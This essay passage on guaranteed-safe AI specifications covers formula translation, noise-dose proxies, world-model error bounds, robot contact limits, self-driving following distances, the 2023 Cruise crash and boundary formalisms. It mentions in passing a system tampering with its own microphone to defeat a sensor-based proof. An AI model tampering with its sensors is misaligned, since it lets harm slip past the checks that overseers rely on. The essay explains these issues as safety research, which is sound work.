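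Their main measure, pass@k, also needs careful reading. It is the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. If a model produces n formulas and c of them are correct, the estimate is:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. A model that is right in two attempts out of five scores 40% for one attempt, 90% for three and 100% for five. The 100% score is only useful if somebody can pick out the correct formulas. Consistency does not show that the formulas are correct, because a model can write the same wrong formula five times.

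A wrong formula may go unnoticed through the rest of the process, because the verifier can prove that a system satisfies a mistranslated requirement as rigorously as a correctly translated one. Newcomb and Ochoa had each model explain which words in the requirement led to which part of the formula, and they recommend a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI to find cases where two candidate specifications disagree. For the headphones, such a case might be an alarm that stops at 9:05 followed by music at 100 decibels at 9:10. Most people can say, without knowing any formal logic, whether that should be allowed.

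### What the sensor reports

The formula is meant to apply to sound at the eardrum, but the system only has a reading from a microphone, perhaps on the other side of the room. To narrow this gap, NIOSH requires employers to calibrate their instruments, and suggests that measuring each task separately may be more accurate for workers who move around. It also reduces the labelled ratings of ear protection, because workers get less protection in practice than manufacturers measure in laboratories. NIOSH subtracts 25% from the rating of earmuffs, 50% from that of mouldable earplugs and 70% from that of other earplugs, so an earplug labelled 30 decibels may count for only 9.

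The range of sound an instrument records can make its reading differ from the dose calculated with the formula. NIOSH requires instruments to add up sound between 80 and 140 dBA. By its formula, 24 hours at 79 dBA would use 75% of the daily dose, but an instrument that ignored sound below 80 dBA would record no dose.

Engineers can deal with ordinary sensor error by leaving a margin. If they have good evidence that the true level is never more than 2 decibels above the reading, they can prove that the reading stays at or below 78 decibels and conclude that the true level stays at or below 80. This margin does not cover errors caused by a system tampering with the microphone.

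Besides sound measurements, NIOSH recommends a yearly hearing test for every worker whose average exposure reaches 85 dBA. If a worker's hearing at any tested pitch gets worse by 15 decibels and a second test within 30 days confirms it, the employer has to act. The hearing tests measure the harm itself, so they check the whole chain. Hearing loss among workers whose recorded dose was within the limit suggests that one of the steps has failed. This works because noise usually damages hearing gradually and the employer can still protect what is left. There is no equivalent test for a catastrophe, which might itself be the first clear sign that the proxy was wrong.

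### The gap between the model and the world

A proof shows that the formula holds in the world model, but not that the model fits the world. Suppose engineers prove that a music player never exceeds 80 decibels, using a model of the headphones that come with it. If the owner plugs in a more sensitive pair, the sound can exceed 80 decibels and may damage their hearing, even though the proof is still valid.

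Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to estimate how much this matters. Suppose the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, and a verifier has proved that a policy meets the specification for n steps. The policy will then meet it in the real world with a probability of at least:

(1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.001 and each step lasts one minute, the model is 99.9% reliable each minute, but the guarantee falls to about 37% after 1,000 steps, which is less than 17 hours. A 99% guarantee over the same period would require an ε of about 0.00001.

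The 37% is a lower bound, and the true probability may be much higher because many modelling errors are harmless. A model that puts a quiet passage at 52 decibels when it is at 54 does not endanger anyone. But a guarantee that assumes the errors are harmless needs a further argument to show that they are.

The verifier cannot supply ε, so it has to be estimated from evidence. As a rule of thumb, it takes about 3,000 consecutive error-free steps to be 95% confident that ε is no more than 0.001, and about 300,000 for 0.00001. The steps also have to be independent and similar to those the system will encounter in use. Dalrymple and colleagues criticise ordinary testing for relying on the same kind of assumption. A proof can reduce how much a safety claim depends on testing, but the estimate of ε still depends on it.

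Because of this gap, Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs apply only to a simplified picture of the world. He adds that they will hold only over short periods, and that even a good model needs data about the starting state of the world, which may be impossible to collect for something as complicated as a human body. He also asks how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one in the proof, with no manufacturing defects or hidden changes.

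Engineers can partly address this by choosing a model that doesn't need this information. Dalrymple and colleagues propose describing people by the full set of things they might do, without trying to predict which they will choose. For the music player, the model would allow the owner to select any volume at any moment. The proof would then have to show that even the highest setting stays below 80 decibels, without using data about the owner's habits or state of mind. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* adds that guarantees that cover short periods can still be useful if the system must pass verification again before each new period and shuts down or switches to a safe mode if it doesn't pass.

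This works for headphones because the worst case is easy to describe and engineers can make it acceptable. It is much harder for other subjects. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the biological models some proposals need would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. A model that covered everything a new molecule might do in the body would probably include serious harm from almost any molecule, so the verifier would have to reject nearly all of them.

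Proponents reply more broadly that every strategy for making AI safe rests on beliefs about the real world that could be wrong. A world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that, unless someone solves alignment in a very ambitious sense, it is not obvious that this approach needs more assumptions than its alternatives, or more contentious ones.

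Dickson could accept all of this and still object to the word "guarantee". The assumptions behind a particular proof are no more likely to be true just because other methods also depend on assumptions. People may also rely more heavily on a system that comes with a certificate, which makes a hidden error more harmful. The guarantee is conditional, and monitoring the system while it runs checks whether the condition still holds. But people easily forget the condition. One commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, for example, called such monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee.

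Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if an AI system can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, sufficiently accurate models of the world must be possible. This inference is weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs to predict the results of the plan it uses, while a safety proof has to cover every plan the system might propose. People also may not be able to read a model that exists inside a powerful AI.

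The better reason to make assumptions explicit is that people can then find and correct them. NIOSH could replace its 5-decibel rate because it had published the rate and the reasons for it, and researchers could compare both with new data. NIOSH took 26 years to make the correction, and OSHA was still using the old rate at that point. An AI developer who discovered a similar mistake in a world model would have to correct it before the system acted on it.

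## Bodily injury expressed as force, speed and distance

Engineers in two fields have defined conditions they can check to prevent sudden injuries from machines, such as broken bones. Designers of factory robots limit how hard a robot may press on or strike a worker, and self-driving car researchers calculate how much room a car needs to avoid a collision.

### Robots that may touch people

Most industrial robots work behind fences or other barriers. In a collaborative application, a person and a robot share a workspace without a barrier between them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for these applications, in 2016. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025), the second edition of ISO 10218-2, incorporated most of it.

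One way to protect the worker is to monitor speed and separation, so that the robot slows or stops before the two can touch. Another, called power and force limiting, permits contact but keeps it gentle. For each region r of the body, a contact has to meet two conditions:

force on r ≤ F_r and pressure on r ≤ p_r

DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains why limits on both force and pressure are necessary. A sharp edge concentrates force on a small area, so the pressure can be harmful even when the force is low. A padded arm spreads its force so widely that the pressure is negligible, but it can still damage deeper tissue or knock someone over. If a contact exceeds either limit, the application fails.

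*Safety of machinery*, a draft ISO document on contact with machines in general, limits both force and pressure. For one group of steady contacts, it allows a force of at most 43 newtons, roughly the weight of a four-kilogram bag, and a pressure of at most 54 newtons per square centimetre. On the smallest contact area it considers, 0.8 square centimetres, a force of 43 newtons reaches both limits. Over 20 square centimetres, the same force produces only about 2 newtons per square centimetre, so only the force limit matters.

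The limits also depend on whether the person can move away. A robot that bumps an arm in open space pushes it aside, but one that traps a hand against a table keeps pressing. ISO/TS 15066 therefore gives limits for clamping, along with scaling factors that convert them into limits for brief impacts. DGUV's guide generally rules out contact with the head and always rules out contact with the eyes and larynx. Designers have to arrange the workspace so that the robot cannot reach them.

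Force only appears once contact has begun, so designers also limit speed beforehand. A textbook calculation shows the connection. Suppose a robot part with mass m and speed v hits a body that yields like a spring of stiffness k. If all the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, then ½mv² = F²/(2k), which gives:

F = v√(mk)

DGUV's guide sets stiffness at 25 newtons per millimetre for the chest and 150 for the forehead. By this formula, a four-kilogram part moving at 0.25 metres per second would press on the chest with about 79 newtons and on the forehead with about 194. Halving the speed would halve both forces.

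Real robots do not follow the formula closely. Testers measure contact forces with a fixed instrument that uses a spring in place of the body, and DGUV reports that changing the spring altered the results only slightly. DGUV lets testers use a single stiff spring for every body region if the robot cannot reach the head or neck. A verifier would need a better model of the collision, or evidence that the formula does not underestimate contact forces.

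### Where the pain limits came from

Since researchers cannot ethically injure volunteers to find out how much force is harmful, they can instead measure when pressure begins to hurt. According to DGUV's *Pain threshold map*, the medical faculty at the University of Mainz did this at 29 points on the body. A machine pressed a blunt metal plunger, 14 millimetres square, against the skin and increased the force by 2 to 5 newtons per second. Volunteers pushed a button when the feeling changed from pressure to pain. Tests on about 100 people produced roughly 9,000 usable measurements.

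Pain is a reasonable stand-in for injury because it usually starts at a lower force, so a limit set at the onset of pain should be nearly sufficient to prevent injury. But the pain threshold differs between people, and from day to day in the same person, so a single limit based on measured thresholds will be too high for some people. Even a painless bump may bruise someone who takes blood thinners.

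The Mainz measurements also support only part of the ISO table. *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* points out that the resulting pressure limits apply only when a fairly sharp part of the robot clamps the body. Slides by Fraunhofer IFF, a German research institute, describe the table as a mixture of values verified on volunteers and unverified values from the literature. Behrens and Zimmermann (2021) write in *Determination of Biomechanical Corridors for the Evaluation of Mechanical Hazards* that nobody had verified the existing limits in experiments with people. That seems too broad given the Mainz study, but it is a fair warning about the force limits and the conversion to impacts.

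Fraunhofer IFF collected new data between 2015 and 2019 by pressing and striking more than 100 volunteers. Behrens and Zimmermann used the results to recalculate the stiffness of the springs in the measuring instruments, because the old values came from the same literature survey as the old limits. They warn that testing robots against the new limits with the old springs would give wrong results and could endanger workers.

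The 2025 standard puts its contact limits in an "informative" annex, which in ISO's usage means guidance. The annex on separation distances is "normative", so it is part of the requirements. A specification for an AI-controlled robot could take numbers from either annex, but the contact limits have less formal authority.

### How far behind is far enough

Unlike a light, slow robot arm, a car on the road usually cannot touch someone safely, so the proxy becomes distance. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They wanted an alternative to proving safety by mileage. They calculated that a developer would have to drive a car about 30 billion miles to show that it causes no more than one death per billion hours, and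 then start again after any change to the planning software.

The simplest rule concerns one car following another. The rear car has speed v and the front car has speed v_f. The front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking the rule allows for. The rear car takes a response time ρ to react, and in the worst case it accelerates at rate a during that time. It then brakes at b_min or harder.

Before it starts to brake, the rear car travels vρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v + ρa. It needs another (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) to stop. The front car travels v_f²/(2b_max) before it stops. The rear car avoids a collision if the gap is at least the difference between the two stopping distances:

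d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + ρa)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero. Comparing the final positions is enough because the rule assumes that the front car brakes harder. Once the two cars reach the same speed, the front car becomes the slower one and the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. Let ρ be 0.5 seconds, a be 2 m/s², b_min be 4 m/s² and b_max be 8 m/s². Then:

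d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 ≈ 40.4 metres

If b_max is 6 instead, the last term becomes 33.3 and the required distance falls to about 32 metres.

| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Required gap | Gap in seconds at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 32.0 m | 1.6 |
| 8 m/s² | 40.4 m | 2.0 |
| No limit (stops instantly) | 65.4 m | 3.3 |

The proof holds for every row, so the protection depends on the assumed parameters. If the rear car keeps a gap of 32 metres but the front car brakes at 8 m/s², harder than assumed, the rear car can follow the rule exactly and still hit the stationary front car at about 29 kilometres per hour. A front car that runs into a lorry will stop faster than any brakes would allow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. They also note that the most cautious setting would prevent normal traffic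 flow, and argue that regulators should choose the values.

Under the full rule, when the gap becomes too small, the rear car may accelerate by no more than a during the response time and must then brake by at least b_min until the gap is safe again. If it has stopped, it must stay stopped while the situation is dangerous. A car that starts with a safe gap will always return to a safe gap or stop before it hits anything, and repeating this argument for each dangerous episode covers the whole journey. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later gave formal theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and towards each other.

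RSS guarantees that a car will not cause a crash as long as its assumptions hold, but the car can still be in a crash that others cause. A car surrounded on a motorway cannot stop other cars from steering into it, and it could avoid every such position only by not driving. The rules formalise a duty of care, a legal idea that separates causing harm from being present when it happens. If all drivers kept to the rules and the assumptions, there would be no collisions.

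The distance formula has no term for a human body. Even if a car keeps its distance, braking hard enough to do so can injure a passenger who is standing or not wearing a seat belt.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact sent her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise. The driverless car hit her, ran over her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. She survived with severe injuries.

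Cruise hired a law firm, Quinn Emanuel, to review its conduct and an engineering firm, Exponent, to investigate the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into one timeline. Smith (2024) points out that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, which is a reason for caution about its judgments of the company. The times and speeds come mainly from Exponent:

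- 0.78 seconds before impact, the woman entered the car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead. The car was travelling at 18.4 mph. Immediate braking would have avoided her.
- 0.25 seconds before impact, the software sent commands to brake and steer. By then the car had reached 19.1 mph.
- At impact, the car was travelling at 18.6 mph. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact.
- 1.78 seconds after impact, the car came to a stop with the woman underneath.
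- 1.83 seconds after impact, it started to pull over and dragged her at up to 7.7 mph.
- 8.8 seconds after impact, it stopped for good.

The car stayed well below the 25 mph speed limit throughout and dragged her at about the pace of a runner, so a limit on speed alone would have permitted the dragging. A limit on contact force would have forbidden the first impact, but the car did not directly measure the force on her body. The draft *Safety of machinery* also excludes secondary risks after the initial contact, such as dragging.

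A better condition would be "if a person is within two metres, do not move". In temporal logic, this is G (person within 2 m → speed = 0). The car could have satisfied this condition according to its own software while violating it on the street. The software last classified the woman as a pedestrian 0.3 seconds before impact. Her feet and lower legs remained visible to a side camera, and the software briefly detected them but did not classify or track them. A proof about the car's planned movements would not have helped, because the software's description of the surroundings omitted the person the car was dragging.

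Engineers could make the condition more robust by keeping a pedestrian the car has lost track of in the model until sensors show that the space is clear. This is the same cautious approach as allowing for everything a person might do. Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote operator's permission to move after losing track of someone it had probably struck. Exponent acknowledged that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and investigated before driving on.

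The car was pulling over to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman explains that this means only a stable stopped condition meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Pulling over is also an obvious choice for the backup controller in a guaranteed-safe car, but in San Francisco it made the injuries worse. A specification that describes the safe state as "stopped at the side of the road" leaves out what may happen on the way there.

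Another physical measurement did limit the harm. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and made a wheel slip, which put the software into a degraded mode that stopped the car. Otherwise it might have dragged her up to 100 feet. This worked without the software having to recognise a person, which is a good reason to combine proxies that depend on different sensors.

The first impact also shows how a response rule can permit an avoidable injury. With the parameters from the earlier example, a car travelling at 18.4 mph needs about 15 metres to guarantee that it stops before a stationary obstacle. The woman appeared less than 7 metres away. The example allowed a response time of half a second, which is about how long the Cruise car took to send its braking command. Yet Exponent found that the car would have avoided her if it had braked at once. RSS also requires a car to avoid an accident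 if it can do so without causing another, and it treats pedestrians separately, so the following-distance formula alone does not determine how RSS would judge such a case.

Earlier, the car had sped up by 8 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a machine-learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The paths the car predicted for her and the other vehicle were consistent with a collision between them, but its software did not account for that possibility, which a worst-case model would have had to include.

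### Whose body the limit fits

Even a correctly measured force may injure one person and leave another unharmed. According to DGUV, the Mainz researchers tested 100 healthy people aged 18 to 66, 57 of them men. This sample is a reasonable match for the 2025 robot standard, which assumes that the people near the machine are working adults. The results are much less informative about children, older people or anyone with fragile bones.

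Car safety engineers test cars with dummies that contain sensors, and compare the readings with limits meant to predict injury. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, says that early dummy designs focused on a midsize man. Developers then scaled the design to represent a small woman and a large man. A woman's body differs from a man's in more than size, so a limit that suits the original dummy may predict women's injuries less well.

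In 2019, researchers at the University of Virginia reported that belted women had 73% greater odds of serious injury in frontal crashes than belted men. They controlled for crash severity, the occupant's age, height and body mass index, and the car's model year. The figure became widely known and disputed. *Occupant Sex Equity and Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes how people cited it as evidence that designers had considered only men.

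*Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (Craig, Atwood and colleagues, 2026) examined a broader set of American crashes from 2000 to 2022. The researchers fitted 150 statistical models, one for each combination of 25 kinds of injury and six types of crash, and controlled for up to 23 other factors. Women had significantly higher odds of injury in 39 models, and men in none. If there were no real differences, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction. The injury categories overlap, so this comparison is rough, but the imbalance is hard to dismiss.

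The size of the difference depends on the injury. In frontal crashes, women's odds of at least a moderate injury were 46% higher. Their odds of a serious or worse injury were 16% higher, which was not statistically significant and was much less than the 73% from Virginia. The two samples are not directly comparable, because Craig and colleagues included unbelted people and people in every seat. The clearest differences were in arm and leg injuries. In all non-rollover crashes combined, women's estimated odds of death were slightly lower, though this was not significant either. About 68% of the occupants had at least one missing value, which the researchers filled in statistically.

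Newer cars seem to have narrowed the gap. The NHTSA says that the difference in fatalities between women and men fell from 18% to 6.3% in vehicles from 2010 to 2020, and to 2.9% in those from 2015 to 2020. *Vehicle choice, crash differences help explain greater injury risks for women*, from the insurer-funded American research body IIHS, attributes part of the difference to the cars women drive and the crashes they have. These comparisons show that different groups can have different injury rates in cars that undergo the same safety tests. None of them isolates the effect of the dummies, so they do not show how much of the remaining gap comes from calibrating limits on male bodies.

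A safety specification should set its injury threshold for the most vulnerable people who may be present. A robot that has to be safe for a frail person must move more slowly or carry less than one designed for healthy workers. Designers also have to know who might come within the robot's reach, which is much easier in a factory than in a home.

ISO avoids that difficulty by excluding consumer robots, service robots and any workplace open to the public from the 2025 standard. The standard therefore does not cover a general-purpose robot that cooks or cleans in somebody's home. The robot's designer could borrow the factory limits and prove that the robot stays below them, but the proof would provide little assurance that a toddler could safely grab the robot's arm.

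## Bodily integrity as a boundary around a person

Limits on force have to cover each body region and kind of contact separately. Dalrymple hoped for a more general rule. If a world model described exactly where each person ends and the surroundings begin, a specification could forbid an AI system from crossing that boundary. The same rule would cover a blade, a virus and a collapsing wall, without anyone having to list in advance all the ways a person can get hurt.

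A person's boundary here is the interface through which all influence between the person and their surroundings should pass. Researchers usually model it as a Markov blanket.

### Markov blankets

Suppose a cold wind cools someone's skin, and nerves in the skin send signals to the brain. Knowing the strength of the wind helps an observer predict what the brain will register. But if the observer already knows the exact state of the skin, also knowing the wind's strength doesn't improve the prediction, because the wind affects the brain only through the skin.

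A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes what is inside statistically independent of what is outside. If V is the inside, E the environment and B the blanket, then:

P(V, E | B) = P(V | B) × P(E | B)

The vertical bar means "given". The wind still affects the brain, but the whole effect goes through the skin.

Judea Pearl introduced the Markov blanket in the 1980s for reasoning with networks of probabilities. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later made it part of a general theory of how living things maintain themselves. Skin is not a perfect Markov blanket, since X-rays pass through it, so a usable definition also needs a measure of leakage.

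### Critch's four parts and two kinds of leakage

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch supplied such a measure in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* (2022). He divides the state of the whole world at each moment into four parts:

- The viscera, V, are everything inside, including thoughts as well as organs.
- The active boundary, A, is the part of the boundary that the inside mainly controls, such as a moving hand or the voice.
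- The passive boundary, P, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the light falling on the retina.
- The environment, E, is everything else.

Influence should flow inward through the passive boundary, P, and outward through the active boundary, A. Critch calls this arrangement an approximate directed Markov blanket and means it to apply to bacteria and nations as well as people. In a living system, as he defines it, the boundary and the inside also make decisions together that maintain the arrangement.

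Another researcher, Scott Garrabrant, admired the work but doubted that every part of a boundary belongs clearly to one side. A person controls where their eye points, for example, but the environment determines what light reaches it. Critch suggested splitting the boundary into fine-grained features and using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to determine which side controls each feature more.

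To measure leakage, Critch uses conditional mutual information. I(X ; Y | Z) is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces the uncertainty about X for someone who already knows Z. One bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin flip. With a prime to mark values one moment later, his formulas are:

Infiltration = Agg I(V′, A′ ; E | V, A, P)

Exfiltration = Agg I(P′, E′ ; V | A, P, E)

Infiltration measures how much knowing about the environment improves predictions of a person's next internal state and actions, beyond what their current state and perceptions allow. Exfiltration measures how much knowing about the person's internal state improves predictions of what happens outside them, beyond what their visible behaviour and surroundings allow. "Agg" combines the values from different moments, for instance by taking their average or maximum. If both quantities are zero, the boundary is perfect.

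### A coin flip that gets inside

Suppose a fair coin is flipped outside a person, and nothing about the person or their perceptions predicts the result. An electrode then bypasses their senses and switches one of their brain cells on for heads and off for tails. Before the flip, the cell's next state is completely uncertain. Knowing the result removes all of that uncertainty, so the infiltration is 1 bit.

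If the electrode sets the cell wrongly 11% of the time, some uncertainty remains even for someone who can see the coin. The infiltration is:

1 − H(0.11), where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(0.11) is almost exactly 0.5, so about half a bit leaks in. An error rate of 50% would reduce the leak to zero, because the cell would then be unrelated to the coin.

If the person simply looks at the coin, the image reaches the retina, which is part of the passive boundary P, in one time step and the brain in the next. Nothing inside changes during the first step. During the second, P already contains the result, so E adds no information. The infiltration is therefore zero, even though the person now knows how the coin landed. This is the right result, because seeing a coin does not violate anyone's boundary.

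However, the result depends on the length of the time step. If one step is long enough for the light to reach the eye and the signal to reach the brain, the starting value of P contains no trace of the coin, and ordinary sight leaks 1 bit, just like the electrode. Critch mentions that one could add a parameter for time resolution but doesn't think it crucial, though it would be for anyone who wanted to use the formula in a specification.

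The measured infiltration also depends on the choice of Agg. If the electrode acts once in 1,000 time steps, the average infiltration is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. An assault is usually brief, so averaging over someone's whole life would bring its measured infiltration close to zero.

The same reasoning applies to information leaving the person. If the person calls out "heads", the information leaves through the active boundary and the exfiltration is zero. If a scanner read the thought directly from the brain, the exfiltration would be 1 bit. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023) connects exfiltration with privacy and the absence of mind-reading, neither of which a limit on physical force would cover.

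### Whether bits track harm

In *«Boundaries», Part 3b* (2022), Critch wants to treat boundaries as more fundamental than preferences, because preferences are subjective and other people can only infer them from behaviour, whereas different observers can often agree on a boundary "just by counting bits of mutual information between variables". That would be an advantage in a specification, because people could check the specification without first agreeing about what is good for anyone.

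Agreeing on the number of bits doesn't establish how harmful a leak is. Suppose a substance enters someone's bloodstream if a coin lands heads, and it bypasses the passive boundary. Then 1 bit leaks in whether the substance is a harmless dye or a deadly poison.

The ranking can even be reversed. If the poison has only a 1% chance of entering, the infiltration is H(0.01), or about 0.08 bits, much less than for the dye. If the poisoner is certain to act, the infiltration is zero, because mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, and here there is no uncertainty to reduce. A system whose attacks were predictable could therefore score better than a harmless one that acted at random.

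Swallowed poison raises a different problem. If the mouth and its sense of taste are part of the passive boundary, the poison has entered by the approved route. A commenter on a later post about boundaries raised the same problem for cells. Viruses generally get into a cell because it lets them in, as it lets in nutrients, not by tearing its membrane. The commenter could not distinguish viruses from nutrients without referring to the cell's preferences, which the theory was meant to avoid.

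Beyond the two formulas, Critch's full definition describes a living system by a decision rule, which takes the current V, A and P and gives probabilities for the next V and A. If a rule describes someone perfectly, infiltration must be zero, because the rule depends on E only through P. A system survives for as long as its rule remains a good description of it. A fatal poison makes the rule stop fitting, whether it is swallowed or injected, and harmless dye does not. This criterion comes much closer to harm, but it measures whether the person keeps functioning, so a painful injury that heals might hardly change how well the rule fits.

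### Dalrymple's definition of piercing

Chris Lakin proposed in *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* (2024) that low infiltration might formalise a good part of what it means for someone to be safe. A commenter asked what would count as "piercing" a boundary and listed awkward examples. Dalrymple replied with his own definition.

He starts with a detailed physical model of the world and a simpler, abstract model of the people in it. In the abstract model, influence reaches a person only through the normal channels. One can compare its predictions with those of the best model that has the same parts but also allows influence to cross the boundary anywhere:

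gap = error of the sealed model − error of the best open model

An action pierces the boundary if it makes this gap larger than it would have been without the action. The boundary therefore divides a causal model and need not coincide with the skin.

This handles the predictable poisoner, provided the sealed model describes ordinary life. Such a model predicts that the person will be walking about tomorrow, and the poisoning makes that prediction wrong even if the poisoning itself was certain. The dye may cause no extra error if the abstract model doesn't track the colour of blood. But the modeller chooses what to track, and one who left out the state of the liver would miss some poisons in the same way.

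Dalrymple applied the definition to the commenter's examples. Distracting someone by talking is probably not a violation, because speech is part of the usual flow of information through the senses. A sound loud enough to cause damage is a violation. Encasing someone's house in concrete while they are inside probably is too, even though nothing touches them, because the abstract model represents people as normally able to walk to nearby streets. If the person were already effectively imprisoned, though, the concrete would add no prediction error.

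The imprisonment example shows a weakness in the definition, which measures departures from what is typical and so can treat an existing restriction as part of the baseline. Dalrymple himself identified advertising as a weak point, because an advert that works in familiar ways would not pierce the boundary, even though familiar advertising is "already pretty bad". He wanted additional criteria for psychological harm, and one option he gave was to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with people at all.

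### What the boundaries were for

In *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* (2024), a dialogue with Lakin, Dalrymple said he wanted to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, most ambitiously, against excluding humans from cooperation. He took these three injunctions from the philosopher Garrett Cullity's book *Concern, Respect, and Cooperation*.

The connection with cooperation is the least obvious. A sufficiently advanced AI might predict people so well that it represents them as part of the environment, like computer game characters that nobody controls. Boundaries would give the AI a way to identify humans in its world model. Designers could then define a cooperative game that includes those humans as players who make their own choices. Dalrymple said he had not thought much about this.

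Lakin had a similar idea, but his version also shows how it could fail. He suggested that other people are sovereign from an observer's perspective only to the extent that the observer lacks information about their internal state. If the observer has a detailed brain scan and can simulate it, the abstraction "falls apart". If so, the protection would be weakest against the systems that understand people best. Designers would have to give people the status of players by rule rather than rely on the AI's ignorance to produce it.

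Dalrymple agreed with Lakin that protecting boundaries would not be enough for safety. A specification would also need to include clean water, clean air and a small set of other requirements. His definition needs these additions because some ways of harming people, such as destroying their food supply, cross no bodily boundary. In terms of the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, boundaries would provide only some of the features on the list.

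### The night-watchman

An injunction restrains only the system that has to obey it. In August 2022, Dalrymple proposed using boundaries more actively, through a "night-watchman" AI that would only guarantee everyone a basic level of security. It would be powerful enough to prevent war, so each citizen could safely have their own AI. Some citizens might be AIs.

He described its utility function as a minimum over all citizens. Each citizen i has a score b_i for boundary violations and a score r_i for access to natural resources. Both are 0 at best, and they become negative when someone violates the citizen's boundary or the citizen's resources fall below a baseline. One way to write the proposal is:

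U = min over all i of min(b_i, r_i)

Suppose Ana has scores of 0 and −1 because she is short of water, Ben has −4 and 0 because someone has injured him, and Chloe has 0 for both. The utility is −4. Giving Ana water would leave it unchanged, while helping Ben until his −4 rose to −1 would raise it by 3. As with the features in the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, luxuries for Ana and Chloe can't make up for Ben's injury.

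A drawback of the minimum is that if Ben's injury is permanent and his score can never rise above −4, the other citizens can fall from 0 to −4 without lowering the utility. The function also gives the same value whether one person is at −4 or a million are. A designer could reduce this problem by comparing the second-worst scores when the worst are equal, and so on, but that would be a different function. Both versions need a common scale for injury and thirst, which counting bits cannot provide.

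The night-watchman also has to respond to violence between citizens. Dalrymple thought it should be able to threaten force credibly, though perhaps only to defend boundaries, including the aggressors' own. Restraining an attacker crosses one boundary to protect another. In the comments on *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* (2023), one person argued that killing Hitler in 1940 would have been ethical on most views, even though it would violate his boundary. The person who replied said the theory might have to minimise net violations, but disliked this because it came close to utilitarianism.

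Lakin objected to giving an AI the task of minimising other people's violations. He also favoured technology that strengthens people's own defences, which would avoid some of the danger of putting one system in charge of everyone's security. Dalrymple openly accepted that a single failure of the night-watchman could be decisive.

### Hard cases

A surgeon operating on a patient crosses the patient's boundary, just as an attacker with a knife would. Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it with the example of two single-celled organisms that exchange DNA. Each opens its boundary according to its own decision rule, so neither violates the other. Researchers call rules for such openings boundary protocols. Dalrymple told Lakin that without them, nothing would stop "an overzealous boundary-protector" from blocking an operation the patient had agreed to. He thought Critch's full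 vision of boundary protocols would be strictly better than his own approach if it worked, but he could not see how to fill in the mathematics.

Permission also has a scope. In Critch's example, a customer lets an electrician in to repair a thermostat. If the electrician makes the thermostat send emails from the customer's account, he has exceeded his permission, even though he has only touched electrical equipment. Likewise, a patient who agrees to have a tumour removed has not agreed to give up a kidney. The formalism can detect the incision and perhaps record a signature as an action at the active boundary. Someone must still decide whether the consent of a frightened, misled or very young patient is valid, and who chooses for a patient who is unconscious.

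The formalism counts treating a person's cancer without permission as a violation, but not the cancer itself if it arose inside their Markov blanket. The answer is less clear when the cause came from outside. If someone breathed in asbestos fibres decades ago, the fibres crossed the boundary then, and the tumour is a late consequence. A specification would have to define how far back to look and how much of the harm to attribute to the crossing.

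In a comment on the dialogue, Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, an AI safety organisation, asked whether euthanasia is always a violation if bodily boundaries depend on the continuation of life. Under Critch's theory, the patient's decision rule may authorise the act, as it does in surgery. But Critch defines a living system by its tendency to perpetuate itself, and his example of a harmless crossing leaves the decision rule able to continue operating, whereas euthanasia deliberately ends it. People would have to decide whether authority over the boundary includes authority to end it, which they already disagree about.

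Miyazono also asked when a fetus or baby gets its own boundary. A commenter on Critch's post had raised the same difficulty about both ends of life, since a child gains independence over many years and a dying person may lose it just as slowly. Measuring boundaries by degree could represent these changes. *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (Possati, 2025) replaces the yes-or-no question of whether a blanket exists with a number between 0 and 1 at each point in space, which measures how independent inside and outside are. This number might rise during pregnancy and after birth. But it wouldn't mark the point at which protection begins, and nothing in the mathematics makes statistical independence the right basis for protecting a newborn, who depends on others for everything.

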